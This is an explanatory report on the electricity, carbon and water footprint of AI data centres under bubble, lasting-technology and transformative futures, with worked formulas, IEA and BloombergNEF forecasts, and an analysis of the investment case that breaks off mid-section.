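# The environmental footprint of AI if it proves a bubble, a lasting technology or a transformative one

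## Three futures for AI and how a data centre's footprint is calculated

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Power plants emit carbon dioxide to supply that electricity, factories emit more to make the chips and servers, and both data centres and power plants consume water for cooling. The electricity, emissions and water make up AI's direct footprint. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres of all kinds, including the many that do little AI work, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. One gigawatt (GW) of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, supplies 8.76 TWh over a year, so 485 TWh is what about 55 such reactors would produce running continuously for a year.

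How that figure changes depends mostly on how much AI people will want and pay for, which nobody knows. Three futures cover the range of possibilities.

In the bubble future, investment in AI exceeds what customers will pay, and spending on data centres collapses. This could happen even if people keep using AI, because the prices they pay might never repay the builders. The IEA considers the risk large enough to matter for energy. Data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so growth in electricity use now depends partly on investor sentiment in capital markets.

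In the lasting-technology future, AI proves useful and spreads through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Demand rises each year, as fast as firms reorganise their work.

In the transformative future, AI either can do most human work or speeds up research and economic growth far beyond historical rates. The only obvious limit on demand for computing is then how much the world can build and power.

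These three futures are a simplification, because they can follow one another or overlap. A crash in one decade could be followed by steady growth in the next, and AI might transform the economy and still ruin the people who financed it too early.

### How official scenarios divide the same ground

Governments and think tanks have described similar sets of futures, though they usually sort them by what AI can do and cover money only in the details. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test their policies, has five scenarios across three trajectories, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off.

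Its "Slow Burn" scenario comes closest to a bubble. Progress slows after 2028, and a market correction that year tightens credit and puts many start-ups out of business, while the largest technology companies survive. The market has mostly recovered by 2030, and people use AI widely throughout. "Open Frontier" also has a correction in 2028, but it happens because businesses switch to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the valuations of the leading developers fall. Both crashes have only a mild effect on electricity use because the computers stay in use.

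On the middle trajectory, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. The two scenarios there, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", differ mainly in whether people stay involved in the work or lose it. Both are therefore on the border between a lasting technology and a transformative one. "Take-Off" is clearly transformative, with AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The Government Office for Science does not assign likelihoods to the five scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of them all.

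The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated control over it is. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes "The Plateau", at the slow end, in which developers run out of good training data and investors lose patience. In one of its two endings, AI stocks plunge, but coding assistants and digital companions each keep tens of millions of users, and better chips and smaller models keep cutting the energy each task needs. In the other, a last, enormous training run succeeds and the hype returns. At the fast end, AI systems improve themselves and progress keeps accelerating.

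The Plateau has capabilities flattening by late 2026, which looks too early. The Government Office for Science cites tests in which the length of software tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The outline would still hold if the date were later. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (OECD, 2026) covers the same span with four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

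Demand defines the three futures here because a model's capability affects its footprint only through how much the model is used. A mediocre model built into every search engine may have a much larger footprint than a brilliant one that few people run.

### What a data centre does with electricity

Servers, the computers that process data, use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage uses about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling ranges from about 7% at an efficient site to over 30% at an inefficient one. The rest goes to lighting, offices and losses in the equipment that converts power and keeps it steady.

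The relevant servers for AI are those with accelerators, which are specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many calculations in parallel. These servers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training happens in long bursts and builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers in response to huge amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it continues for as long as there are users.

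Developers also use a good deal of computing power on experiments before the final training run. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence*, cite a 2022 breakdown from Facebook in which experiments took about 10% of the power for machine learning, training 20% and inference 70%. Those figures cover recommendation systems as well as language models and predate the chatbot boom, so the split at an AI developer today could be quite different.

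Engineers measure the overhead with power usage effectiveness, or PUE: all the electricity a data centre uses, divided by what its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that nothing went on cooling or losses. The data tables in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) give these estimates for 2025:

| Type of data centre | Total electricity (TWh) | Computing equipment (TWh) | PUE |
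|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale (giant sites of firms such as Google and Amazon) | 200 | 177 | 1.13 |
| Colocation and service provider (space or computers for rent) | 170 | 114 | 1.49 |
| Enterprise (a business's or institution's own) | 115 | 61 | 1.89 |
| World | 485 | 352 | 1.38 |

The overhead is the difference between the two world totals, 133 TWh. If every site had matched the hyperscale average, world consumption would have been about 398 TWh, a large but one-time saving of some 87 TWh.

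### The formula for carbon

A data centre's emissions over a year come from one multiplication and one addition:

*emissions = computing power × hours × utilisation × PUE × carbon intensity + embodied emissions*

Computing power here means the most electricity the computing equipment can draw, measured in watts. Utilisation is its average draw as a share of that maximum. Carbon intensity is the number of grams of carbon dioxide emitted for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. Embodied emissions come from making the chips, servers and buildings, and analysts usually spread them over the years the equipment will last.

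If a site has 100 megawatts of computing equipment, fully used all year, the equipment consumes 100 MW × 8,760 hours, or 0.876 TWh. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 gives about 1.05 TWh for the whole site. Generating that electricity emits about 420,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on a grid at 400 g/kWh, and about 53,000 tonnes on a grid at 50 g/kWh. The 400 g/kWh figure is close to the present average for data centres. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies some 175 million tonnes now, or about 360 g/kWh.

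Full use is a high assumption, since the world's installed computing equipment draws a little under half of its capacity on average, according to the IEA's figures. At that utilisation and the world average PUE of 1.38, the same 100 megawatts would use about 0.59 TWh. The annual consumption of a data centre reported as "100 megawatts" is therefore uncertain by nearly a factor of two, and its footprint also depends on the grid that supplies it.

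The grid that supplies a data centre can affect its emissions more than engineering choices do. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce estimates for two older language models of almost the same size. Training GPT-3, from the American developer OpenAI, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, a figure that appears to include overhead, on a grid at 429 g/kWh and emitted about 552 tonnes. BLOOM's computers used 433 megawatt-hours, or about 520 with overhead at a PUE of 1.2. Its grid was at 57 g/kWh, and training emitted about 30 tonnes. BLOOM therefore needed about 40% of GPT-3's electricity and caused about 5% of its emissions.

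A single training run uses far less electricity than a data centre does in a year. The same report gives an estimate of 7,200 megawatt-hours for training GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. The 100-megawatt example site uses that much in two and a half days.

Carbon intensity also depends on the accounting method. A location-based figure uses the emissions of the grid that supplies the site. A market-based figure lets the company subtract renewable electricity for which it has bought certificates, even if that power was supplied elsewhere or at another hour. Rottenberg and colleagues note the criticism that market-based reports may considerably understate data-centre emissions. Location-based figures are safer for comparing futures, because trading certificates does not change what local power plants burn in a given hour.

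Embodied emissions are the least certain term. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2021 review that put them at 30% of all emissions from information and communication technology. That figure includes phones and laptops, which sit idle most of the day, so the share for a busy data centre is probably lower. If the 30% did hold for the example site on the 400 g grid, manufacturing and construction would add 180,000 tonnes to the 420,000 tonnes from electricity. On the 50 g grid, emissions from electricity would fall but the 180,000 tonnes would not change, so they would make up more than three-quarters of the total.

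### The formula for water

Water follows the same pattern, with one term for the site and one for the power plants behind it:

*water = computing energy × WUE + total electricity × water use per kWh at power plants*

WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is the number of litres of water a data centre consumes on site for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. The second term is multiplied by the site's total electricity use, which is larger because it includes overhead. For the example site, each litre per kilowatt-hour of WUE adds 876 million litres a year, and each litre per kilowatt-hour at the power plants adds about 1.05 billion. A full account would also add the water used by chip factories, just as the carbon formula includes embodied emissions.

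Published water figures often conflate withdrawal and consumption, which differ about tenfold. Withdrawal is all the water that a power plant or data centre takes in. Consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. For 2023, Rottenberg and colleagues quote IEA estimates of around 5,500 billion litres withdrawn for data centres and 560 billion consumed. Dividing consumption by that year's 360 TWh gives about 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the example site would consume roughly 1.6 billion litres a year. This average is a poor guide to any one place, because consumption depends on the cooling method, climate and type of power plant, and the same consumption matters more in a drought.

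### Which terms the three futures change

A crash first affects computing power, because companies stop adding servers. Utilisation and operating hours then fall as servers sit idle or operators switch them off. Carbon intensity barely changes in the short run. The emissions from making the servers have already occurred, so each useful calculation accounts for a larger share of them.

Electricity use would also fall more slowly than demand, because servers draw power even when idle. The IEA models a server's power use as a fixed idle draw plus an amount that rises with the workload. If the idle draw were a fifth of the maximum (an illustrative figure), halving the workload from 80% of capacity to 40% would cut the server's electricity use by 38%, from 84% of its maximum to 52%. Operators would get the rest of the saving only by turning servers off.

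In the lasting-technology future, the footprint depends on how many calculations people want and how many a watt can deliver. Both grow, but the formula includes only their ratio, which is the number of watts needed. PUE and carbon intensity also have time to fall over decades, so a world with far more AI could have a footprint that rises slowly, or for some periods not at all.

In the transformative future, computing power outweighs most of the other terms. Since PUE cannot drop below 1.0, perfect cooling would save the example site only a sixth of its electricity, far less than a tenfold increase in servers would add. Only carbon intensity has a comparable range. Moving from 400 to 50 g/kWh cuts emissions from electricity by a factor of eight. A very large AI sector on clean power could therefore emit less from its electricity than a much smaller one on coal and gas, provided clean power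 plants came online as fast as the chips.

### Consumption in 2024 and 2025

All three futures start from the same level of electricity use. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, after their use had grown by 12% a year for five years, according to the IEA. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, 17% more than in 2024. Global electricity demand grew by 3% that year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The 485 TWh was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. The United States (224 TWh), China (117 TWh) and Europe (72 TWh) accounted for 85% of data centres' electricity use in 2025.

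These figures are modelled estimates, because nobody meters the world's data centres as a group. The IEA starts from server shipments, works out how many servers are in service and how much electricity they use, and multiplies that by a PUE for each region and type of site. It applies American estimates of server utilisation worldwide. Company reports offer only a partial check. For example, the IEA had to derive the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business from the company's water disclosures.

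AI's own share is even more uncertain. The most commonly quoted figure, growth of about 50% in 2025, refers to electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of accelerator-equipped servers. The IEA expects these sites to use around 465 TWh in 2030, a little more than triple their 2025 level. Together, these figures imply that they used roughly 100 TWh in 2024 and 150 TWh in 2025. They would then account for about 50 TWh of the 70 TWh increase in all data centres' electricity use in 2025.

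But that counts buildings rather than AI work. Some AI runs on ordinary servers in ordinary data centres, and accelerators also do scientific computing that few people would call AI. Rottenberg and colleagues cite the IEA's explanation for why published estimates of AI's share vary so widely. AI is now part of so many services that separating it from other computing gets harder each year, operators publish little about the energy each type of work uses, and studies define AI differently. For example, a definition may include or exclude the systems that rank search results or choose advertisements, and at a company like Facebook that choice could change the total a good deal. The AI-focused sites, which can at least be counted, used a little under a third of data-centre electricity in 2025, or about half a percent of the world's electricity.

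## What electricity forecasts assume about the AI market

Forecasts of data-centre electricity use start from roughly the same figure, 485 TWh in 2025. Forecasters then have to estimate indirectly how much computing people will buy. The IEA estimates how many servers manufacturers will ship. Some analysts count announced projects and applications for grid connections, others extend past growth, and a few researchers ask experts. Each method relies on a guess about the AI market, and the guesses differ widely. Published figures for AI's electricity use in 2030 range from about 465 TWh to more than 2,300 TWh.

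### How the IEA counts servers

The IEA uses a method that the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed over two decades. It starts with yearly server shipments, past and projected, because a server cannot use electricity until someone has built and shipped it. Most of the shipment numbers come from the market-research firm IDC, and the IEA compares them with estimates from other firms, including Omdia.

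The modellers then estimate how many servers are in use from yearly shipments and how long a server lasts. They estimate the number of storage drives from disk shipments, and the amount of network equipment from the number of ports on the servers.

The modellers then calculate power use from each server's idle draw, maximum draw and workload. For maximum draw, the IEA uses the most a server draws in operation, which can differ from the manufacturer's rating, especially for servers with accelerators. The modellers do this separately for hyperscale, colocation and enterprise sites, multiply each result by the PUE for that type of site, and add up the totals.

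In its model, the IEA uses lists of planned data centres only to divide the world's servers among regions. A burst of announcements in Texas could therefore raise the United States' share of servers without changing the world total.

In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, annual shipments of accelerators are 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, in line with Omdia's forecast. By 2030, operators are adding about 20 GW of servers with accelerators each year, not counting cooling or conventional servers. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grows faster than shipments, more than tripling to 465 TWh, because each year's new servers add to those already running.

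### Turning shipments into terawatt-hours

Twenty gigawatts of servers running at full power for a year would use 175 TWh. If they drew 60% of their maximum on average (an illustrative figure), they would use 105 TWh, and a PUE of 1.2 would bring the total for the whole site to about 126 TWh. One year's shipments would then use slightly more electricity than all of China's data centres used in 2025.

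That answer depends on utilisation and on how long servers last, neither of which the shipment figure includes. At 48% utilisation, the IEA's average for all installed equipment, the same servers would use about 101 TWh, and at 80% they would use 168 TWh. Server lifetime determines how many years' shipments are running at once.

The table below shows the effect of both. It assumes that shipments grow in a straight line from 9 GW in 2025 (20 GW divided by 2.2) to 20 GW in 2030, and that PUE is 1.2. Each figure is the yearly rate of consumption at the end of 2030, in TWh.

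| Servers still running | Capacity (GW) | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation | 80% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those shipped in 2030 only | 20 | 84 | 126 | 168 |
| Three-year life | 53 | 225 | 337 | 450 |
| Four-year life | 67 | 281 | 422 | 563 |
| Five-year life | 78 | 329 | 493 | 657 |
| Six-year life | 87 | 367 | 550 | 734 |

The same shipments can therefore imply electricity use of anywhere from 225 to 734 TWh. The IEA's 465 TWh lies between the four-year and five-year results at 60% utilisation, which is reassuring, but the match is loose because AI-focused data centres also contain ordinary servers and storage. In addition, the power each accelerator draws is rising, so the real starting point in 2025 was probably below 9 GW, and servers that arrive during 2030 run for only part of that year.

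Server lifetime also determines how much of the 126 TWh is growth. If servers last five years, the 20 GW that arrive in 2030 replace the 9 GW shipped in 2025, and the net addition is about 69 TWh. If they last three years, the new servers replace the larger shipments of 2027, and the net addition is only about 41 TWh. Owners decide when to retire servers partly on commercial grounds. A shortage of power gives them a reason to replace working accelerators with more efficient ones, but owners who are short of money will probably keep the old ones.

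### What a shipment forecast assumes about customers

A forecast of server shipments predicts what data-centre owners will buy from manufacturers. The model does not directly estimate whether the owners' customers will pay enough to justify those purchases.

The IEA estimates that its central growth projection implies $3.9 trillion of spending on data centres from 2026 to 2030, or about $780 billion a year. The largest cloud companies and some newer rivals have announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on data centres. The two figures do not cover exactly the same spending, but the projection seems to require spending to stay near its 2026 level through 2030. That would be cautious if the boom continued, and much too high if investors became unwilling to keep funding it in 2027.

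The IEA also assumes that companies use the servers they buy. In all four of its cases for 2030, the world's data centres draw an average of 48% of their installed capacity. When demand is weaker, companies have fewer servers but keep them just as busy. In none of the cases do companies install accelerators and then find too few customers for them, which is one way a bubble could end.

### Why project lists overstate demand

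Project counts are hard to rely on, though they seem more concrete than sales forecasts because each project has a developer and usually a site. In Texas, according to the IEA, companies had asked ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid, to connect about 63 GW of large loads as of December 2024, around three-quarters of them data centres. The requests reached 130 GW four months later and exceeded 230 GW by January 2026. The highest total demand ERCOT has ever recorded is 85 GW.

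If data centres still made up three-quarters of the requests, they would account for about 172 GW, about 50% more than the 114 GW installed worldwide in 2025. At the IEA's average utilisation, they would use about 725 TWh a year, also about 50% more than the world's data centres used in 2025. Texas had about 8.9 GW of data centres at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF, reported by Utility Dive.

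Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, so a developer can file several applications for one project and build wherever the connection comes first. The same future servers would then be counted more than once. Grid operators have begun to ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should remove some of these requests. Even for real projects, owners tend to request more power than they will need at first, because they often oversize the connection and fill the building with servers gradually.

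Many developers are also new to the business. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports that companies that had never built a data centre were behind 52 of the 100 largest projects announced in the United States. Those 52 projects have a combined capacity of 87 GW. The report concludes that these companies are more likely to run into trouble, but not that they will cancel.

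The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centre schemes in Britain could need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

BloombergNEF's main forecast includes only the data centres the company considers likely to be built, and allows for how long each kind of developer takes. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon need about 5.3 years to plan and build a data centre, while other developers need about 8.4. A project that one of these other developers announced in 2026 might therefore not open until 2034.

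Forecasters can discount grid connection requests too heavily. US data center capacity at the end of 2025 was over 47 GW, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast, and the gap was largest in Texas. Axios' *The data center boom upwardly revised* (2025) reported that the firm expected Texas to reach only 14 GW by 2035, which looks low for a state that already had 8.9 GW. But even three times that forecast would be less than a fifth of the capacity requested from ERCOT by January 2026.

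### Why one forecast jumped and another stayed put

In April 2025, BloombergNEF expected US data centres to need about 78 GW in 2035. It raised the forecast to 106 GW in December, after developers had announced 140 projects within a few months (Marshall, 2025, *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*). In July 2026 it raised the forecast again, to 194 GW, which was 83% more than in December and about two and a half times the April 2025 figure.

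In April 2025 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, and a year later its projection had hardly changed. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gave 950 TWh, rounded from 945 TWh in the data tables.

Much of the difference comes from what the two organisations count. BloombergNEF gives growth in announced projects as the biggest reason for its July revision. Its list of projects had grown by 101 GW since December, and its forecast for 2035 rose by 88 GW. The two increases may not cover the same projects, but the forecast clearly follows announcements closely. Companies can announce projects much faster than chip manufacturers can bring a new factory into operation, which takes about two years, so a forecast based on chip supply can rise less in the short run.

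The two forecasts also cover different years. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by a smaller 52%, to 118 GW, because new projects take so long to build that they mostly open after 2030. The IEA agrees that the period after 2030 is much harder to predict, and it calls its own 2035 range of 942 to 1,637 TWh exploratory.

BloombergNEF's 52% increase to 118 GW for 2030 implies that its December 2025 forecast was about 78 GW, well below the 100 GW that the IEA expects in the United States that year. Part of the increase therefore closed the gap with the IEA. BloombergNEF's 2030 forecast is now 18% above the IEA's, a smaller difference than headlines about an 83% revision suggest.

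The IEA acknowledges that booming investment and longer project lists seemed to call for a higher central projection. It kept the old one because it judges that shortages of equipment, grid connections and finance will limit growth until 2030. In June 2026, during a year of record spending, it still cited bottlenecks as the reason its outlook had barely changed.

Forecasts based on chip sales can be higher than those based on data-centre projects, and they can also differ widely from each other. BloombergNEF has added a second scenario based on Bloomberg Intelligence's outlook for AI chip sales. If nothing else held construction back, those chips would require up to 325 GW of new data-centre capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, an average of about 32 GW a year. The IEA also starts from chips but expects different sales, and its figure for 2030 is 20 GW of servers a year, or about 24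 GW with an allowance for cooling. In the United States, BloombergNEF's chip scenario is 42 GW above its project-based forecast in 2030 and 63 GW above it in 2033.

Utility Dive reports that the highest and lowest estimates of US data-centre capacity in 2030 differ by about 100 GW, twice the country's current capacity. S&P, a financial-information company, expects more than 180 GW. BloombergNEF's estimate of 118 GW is in the middle of the range.

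The IEA's approach looks more dependable for 2030, because the number of servers manufactured limits how much electricity they can use. Its record is too short to prove much. The IEA points out that growth of 17% in 2025 matched its projections, but that 17% is itself an estimate from the IEA's model. The approach mostly loses its advantage for 2035, because manufacturers have not yet decided how many factories to build for chips that will ship in 2034, and their decisions will depend on how well AI sells in the meantime.

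### Extending trends and asking experts

The longest forecasts tend to assume that a rate of growth will continue. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy project that the tech industry will use between 5 and 25 times as much energy in 2040 as it does now. They combined projections from leading consultancies and note that those projections depend on claims by tech firms. Firms that are raising money for data centres have an incentive to give high figures.

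Over 15 years, a fivefold increase requires growth of 11% a year, and a 25-fold increase requires 24%. The lower rate is close to the 12% a year at which data centres' electricity use grew in the five years to 2024. Growth in 2025 was 17%, which would give about a tenfold increase if it continued. The bottom of the Cambridge range therefore requires growth to continue at about its pre-2025 rate, while the top requires it to speed up and stay fast until 2040.

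Because growth compounds, a forecast depends heavily on the trend it starts from. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres kept growing at its 2025 rate of 50% a year, it would rise from roughly 150 TWh to over 65,000 TWh in 15 years, more than twice the world's current electricity use. Nobody forecasts that, but the growth rate alone doesn't show when growth will slow. Forecasters have to assume a date, and their results depend largely on that assumption.

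The Cambridge figures for emissions are harder to accept. In them, data centres' emissions grow by 15% to 30% a year, and their share of global emissions rises from nearly 1.5% to 8% by 2040. But growth of 15% a year for 15 years would multiply data centres' emissions by eight, to about 12% of today's global emissions, and 30% a year would take them to about 77%. The 8% figure fits only if growth is at the bottom of the range and global emissions also rise by half. The starting share of 1.5% looks too high as well, since data centres' electricity produces roughly 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is nearer 0.5% of global carbon dioxide emissions.

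Forecasters can ask experts instead of picking a trend. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* uses low, median and high values taken from the answers of academics, people in the tech sector and others. Experts can account for things that no shipment forecast includes, such as a use for AI that has only just appeared. But each expert's view of the market is reduced to a single number, so nobody can tell whether two experts disagree about customers, chips or efficiency.

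The experts' median forecast for AI alone in 2030 is 1,395 TWh, well above the 1,008 TWh that all data centres use in the IEA's highest case. At a PUE of 1.3, AI's computing equipment would have to draw an average of 122 GW, compared with about 84 GW for the computing equipment in all the world's data centres in the IEA's central projection. If the experts are right, manufacturers will have to ship far more accelerators by 2030 than in the industry forecasts that the IEA uses.

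### What the scenario names refer to

Forecasters give their scenarios names that sound comparable. The table below shows what each scenario covers, with figures in TWh a year. The BloombergNEF figures are converted from gigawatts at 49% utilisation, the IEA's average for the United States. The Cambridge figures apply the projected 5-fold and 25-fold increases to the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024, although the projection covers the whole tech industry.

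| Study | Scenario | Scope | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Headwinds | All data centres, world | 833 | 942 | – |
| IEA | High Efficiency | All data centres, world | 868 | 1,013 | – |
| IEA | Base | All data centres, world | 945 | 1,193 | – |
| IEA | Base | AI-focused data centres, world | 465 | – | – |
| IEA | Lift-Off | All data centres, world | 1,008 | 1,637 | – |
| BloombergNEF | Base | All data centres, US | about 510 | about 830 | – |
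| BloombergNEF | AI chip scenario | Data centres, US | about 690 | – | – |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | AI Flop; Climate-aligned AI (low value) | AI only, world | 530 | – | 995 |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | Median value, no scenario | AI only, world | 1,395 | – | 3,224 |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | AI Race; Climate-misaligned AI (high value) | AI only, world | 2,309 | – | 8,311 |
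| University of Cambridge | Lowest estimate | Tech industry, world | – | – | about 2,100 |
| University of Cambridge | Highest estimate | Tech industry, world | – | – | about 10,400 |

A scenario's name is a poor guide to how much electricity it assumes AI will use. In "AI Flop", AI uses 530 TWh in 2030, which is 14% more than AI-focused data centres use in the IEA's central projection and about three and a half times what they used in 2025. The scopes differ slightly, since the experts estimated AI's use wherever it runs and the IEA counts only AI-focused data centres.

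A low forecast can also describe a future in which AI succeeds. The expert study uses the same 530 TWh for "Climate-aligned AI", a future in which AI helps to cut emissions. In the IEA's High Efficiency case, people use as much AI as in the Base Case, but it takes less electricity.

Electricity use does not fall below its 2025 level in any scenario in the table. In Headwinds, the IEA's scenario of slow adoption and weak investment, the world's data centres still use 72% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025.

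## The case that AI is a bubble, and what a crash would leave behind

None of these scenarios includes a true crash, but the electricity industry has been through something similar. Around 2000, American power companies built hundreds of plants, partly to supply an internet boom that turned out to need little electricity. The most detailed argument for an AI bubble in electricity starts from that episode.

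### The argument for an electricity bubble

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the American energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) argues that power companies could overbuild for AI by hundreds of billions of dollars, even if AI is useful. AI's electricity use equals the number of tasks people pay for multiplied by the electricity each task takes, and he thinks nobody can predict either number. He expects the electricity per task to fall by about 75% a year. At that rate, the number of tasks has to quadruple every year to keep consumption level. A large gas or nuclear plant takes 20 to 30 years to repay its cost, so anyone who builds one for AI is betting on decades of exponential growth in use.

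Construction times add to the power company's risk. A data centre takes about 1.5 to 2.5 years to build, a new gas plant at least four to six, and a nuclear plant ten or more. The power company therefore has to commit its money before it knows whether the data centre will open. It may also depend on very few customers. Five firms accounted for 80% of the growth in data-centre demand projected by Dominion, a large utility in Virginia, so a change of strategy at one of them could make the whole forecast wrong.

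Lovins also doubts that AI will earn enough. He cites David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia and Michael Liebreich, the founder of BloombergNEF, who predicted a revenue gap of about $500 billion for each year that investment kept growing at its late-2024 pace. Competition could keep that gap open, because companies give away many of the services they hope to sell, and small models that run on a laptop or phone can do some of the same work at a fraction of the cost.

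### The 1999 forecast and what happened instead

In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and that prosperity therefore depended on building many more coal plants. Senior officials, including secretaries of energy, believed it. According to Lovins, data centres used 1.9% of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023. The claim also covered computers outside data centres, but they could not have made up the difference. Worldwide, computing services grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018 while data centres used only 6% more electricity, because efficiency improved almost as fast as use grew.

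Between 1997 and 2003, American power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new capacity because they expected rapid growth in demand, some of it from computers. Most of those plants proved unnecessary, and demand took a decade or two to catch up.

Utilities often overestimate electricity demand in calmer times too. Lovins cites a review by RMI, a research organisation he co-founded, which found that US utilities' ten-year forecasts from 2006 to 2023 were too high by an average of 17%. In January 2021 utilities' plans implied that demand would grow by 7% between 2023 and 2035, but by December 2024 they implied 20%.

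The comparison with 1999 was stronger when Lovins made it than it is now. In May 2025 he could point out that AI had barely affected total US electricity consumption, which fell in 2023 and rose by only about 2% in 2024. He put AI's share of data centres' electricity at 11% in 2025. The IEA's later figures put the share used by AI-focused sites at nearly a third, although that counts all the electricity those buildings use. US data centres used 224 TWh in 2025, an increase of 41 TWh, compared with 29 TWh the year before. Some of AI's growth has therefore already happened, unlike the growth the coal industry predicted in 1999. An error as large as the coal industry's is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible and could be costly.

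### How much companies are spending and borrowing

The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025. They and some newer cloud companies planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, more than the entire US energy sector invested in 2024 (slightly less than $600 billion, according to the IEA). An advanced AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. A one-gigawatt site therefore costs $40 billion to $50 billion.

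Until recently, the big companies paid for most of this investment with cash from their existing businesses. The IEA expects capital spending to use up almost all of that cash in 2026. AI companies that normally have plenty of cash issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025, and the $3.9 trillion of data-centre investment that the IEA's central projection implies for 2026 to 2030 will require much more borrowing. Debt makes a crash more dangerous because a company that has borrowed must make its payments on time or hand the data centre over to its creditors, whereas it could wait for customers if it had spent its own cash.

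Stock-market investors have already hesitated once. Between March and October 2025, the value of the largest cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion, and the value of "neo-clouds", newer firms that mostly rent out computing power for AI, more than doubled. By February 2026, the neo-clouds had lost almost all of that gain, and the value of the largest cloud companies had stopped growing.

Even so, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to calculations in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January the four expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. The top of that range was $5 billion lower than in July because Microsoft's suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. That points to a shortage of supply, whereas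 people who think AI is a bubble would expect to see a surplus first.

At the third-quarter rate, these four companies alone would spend $840 billion a year, more than the roughly $780 billion the whole industry would need to spend to meet the IEA's central projection. Not all of this spending goes on data centres, but investment could probably fall somewhat from its late-2026 rate without pulling electricity use below that projection.

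### What AI would have to earn

How much revenue would justify this spending? Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, offer a simple condition that AI revenue has to meet each year:

*AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital*

The first term spreads the cost of the equipment over the years it remains worth using. The last term is the return that lenders and shareholders require. Suppose the whole $715 billion planned for 2026 is spent on AI equipment and investors want 10% a year (both are simplifications). If the equipment lasts five years, it has to earn $143 billion plus about $72 billion, or $215 billion a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. If it lasts three years, it has to earn $310 billion a year. The equipment that companies buy in 2027 will have to bring in additional revenue.

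The payback condition is one of five parts of Wang and Chen's method, which defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash cannot justify. They first sort companies by how much they depend on AI, then estimate what each is worth under several scenarios. They also run statistical tests for share prices that grow at an accelerating rate, measure media attention and new share issues, and calculate payback. They then give each part of the AI industry one of four labels, ranging from "buildout", where cash flows plausibly support the investment, to "fragile bubble". Wang and Chen acknowledge that the price tests are limited, because prices can also accelerate when profits do.

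Wang and Chen propose this method but do not run it on data. They base their verdict, "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", on other people's evidence, so it is an informed opinion that the full method might not confirm. They see the most risk in privately held AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. The leading chip companies look safer because they already make large profits.

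The effect of a crash on AI's footprint would depend on which part of the industry is in a bubble. If hundreds of application start-ups failed, electricity use might hardly change, since their customers could turn to larger companies. But if lenders stopped financing data centres, construction would slow within months.

### The evidence from sales and use

The best argument against a bubble is that customers keep buying. In October 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) described strong AI demand at Amazon. Microsoft's cash flow was well above expectations, according to *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), although some of its rivals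 were relying more on capital markets.

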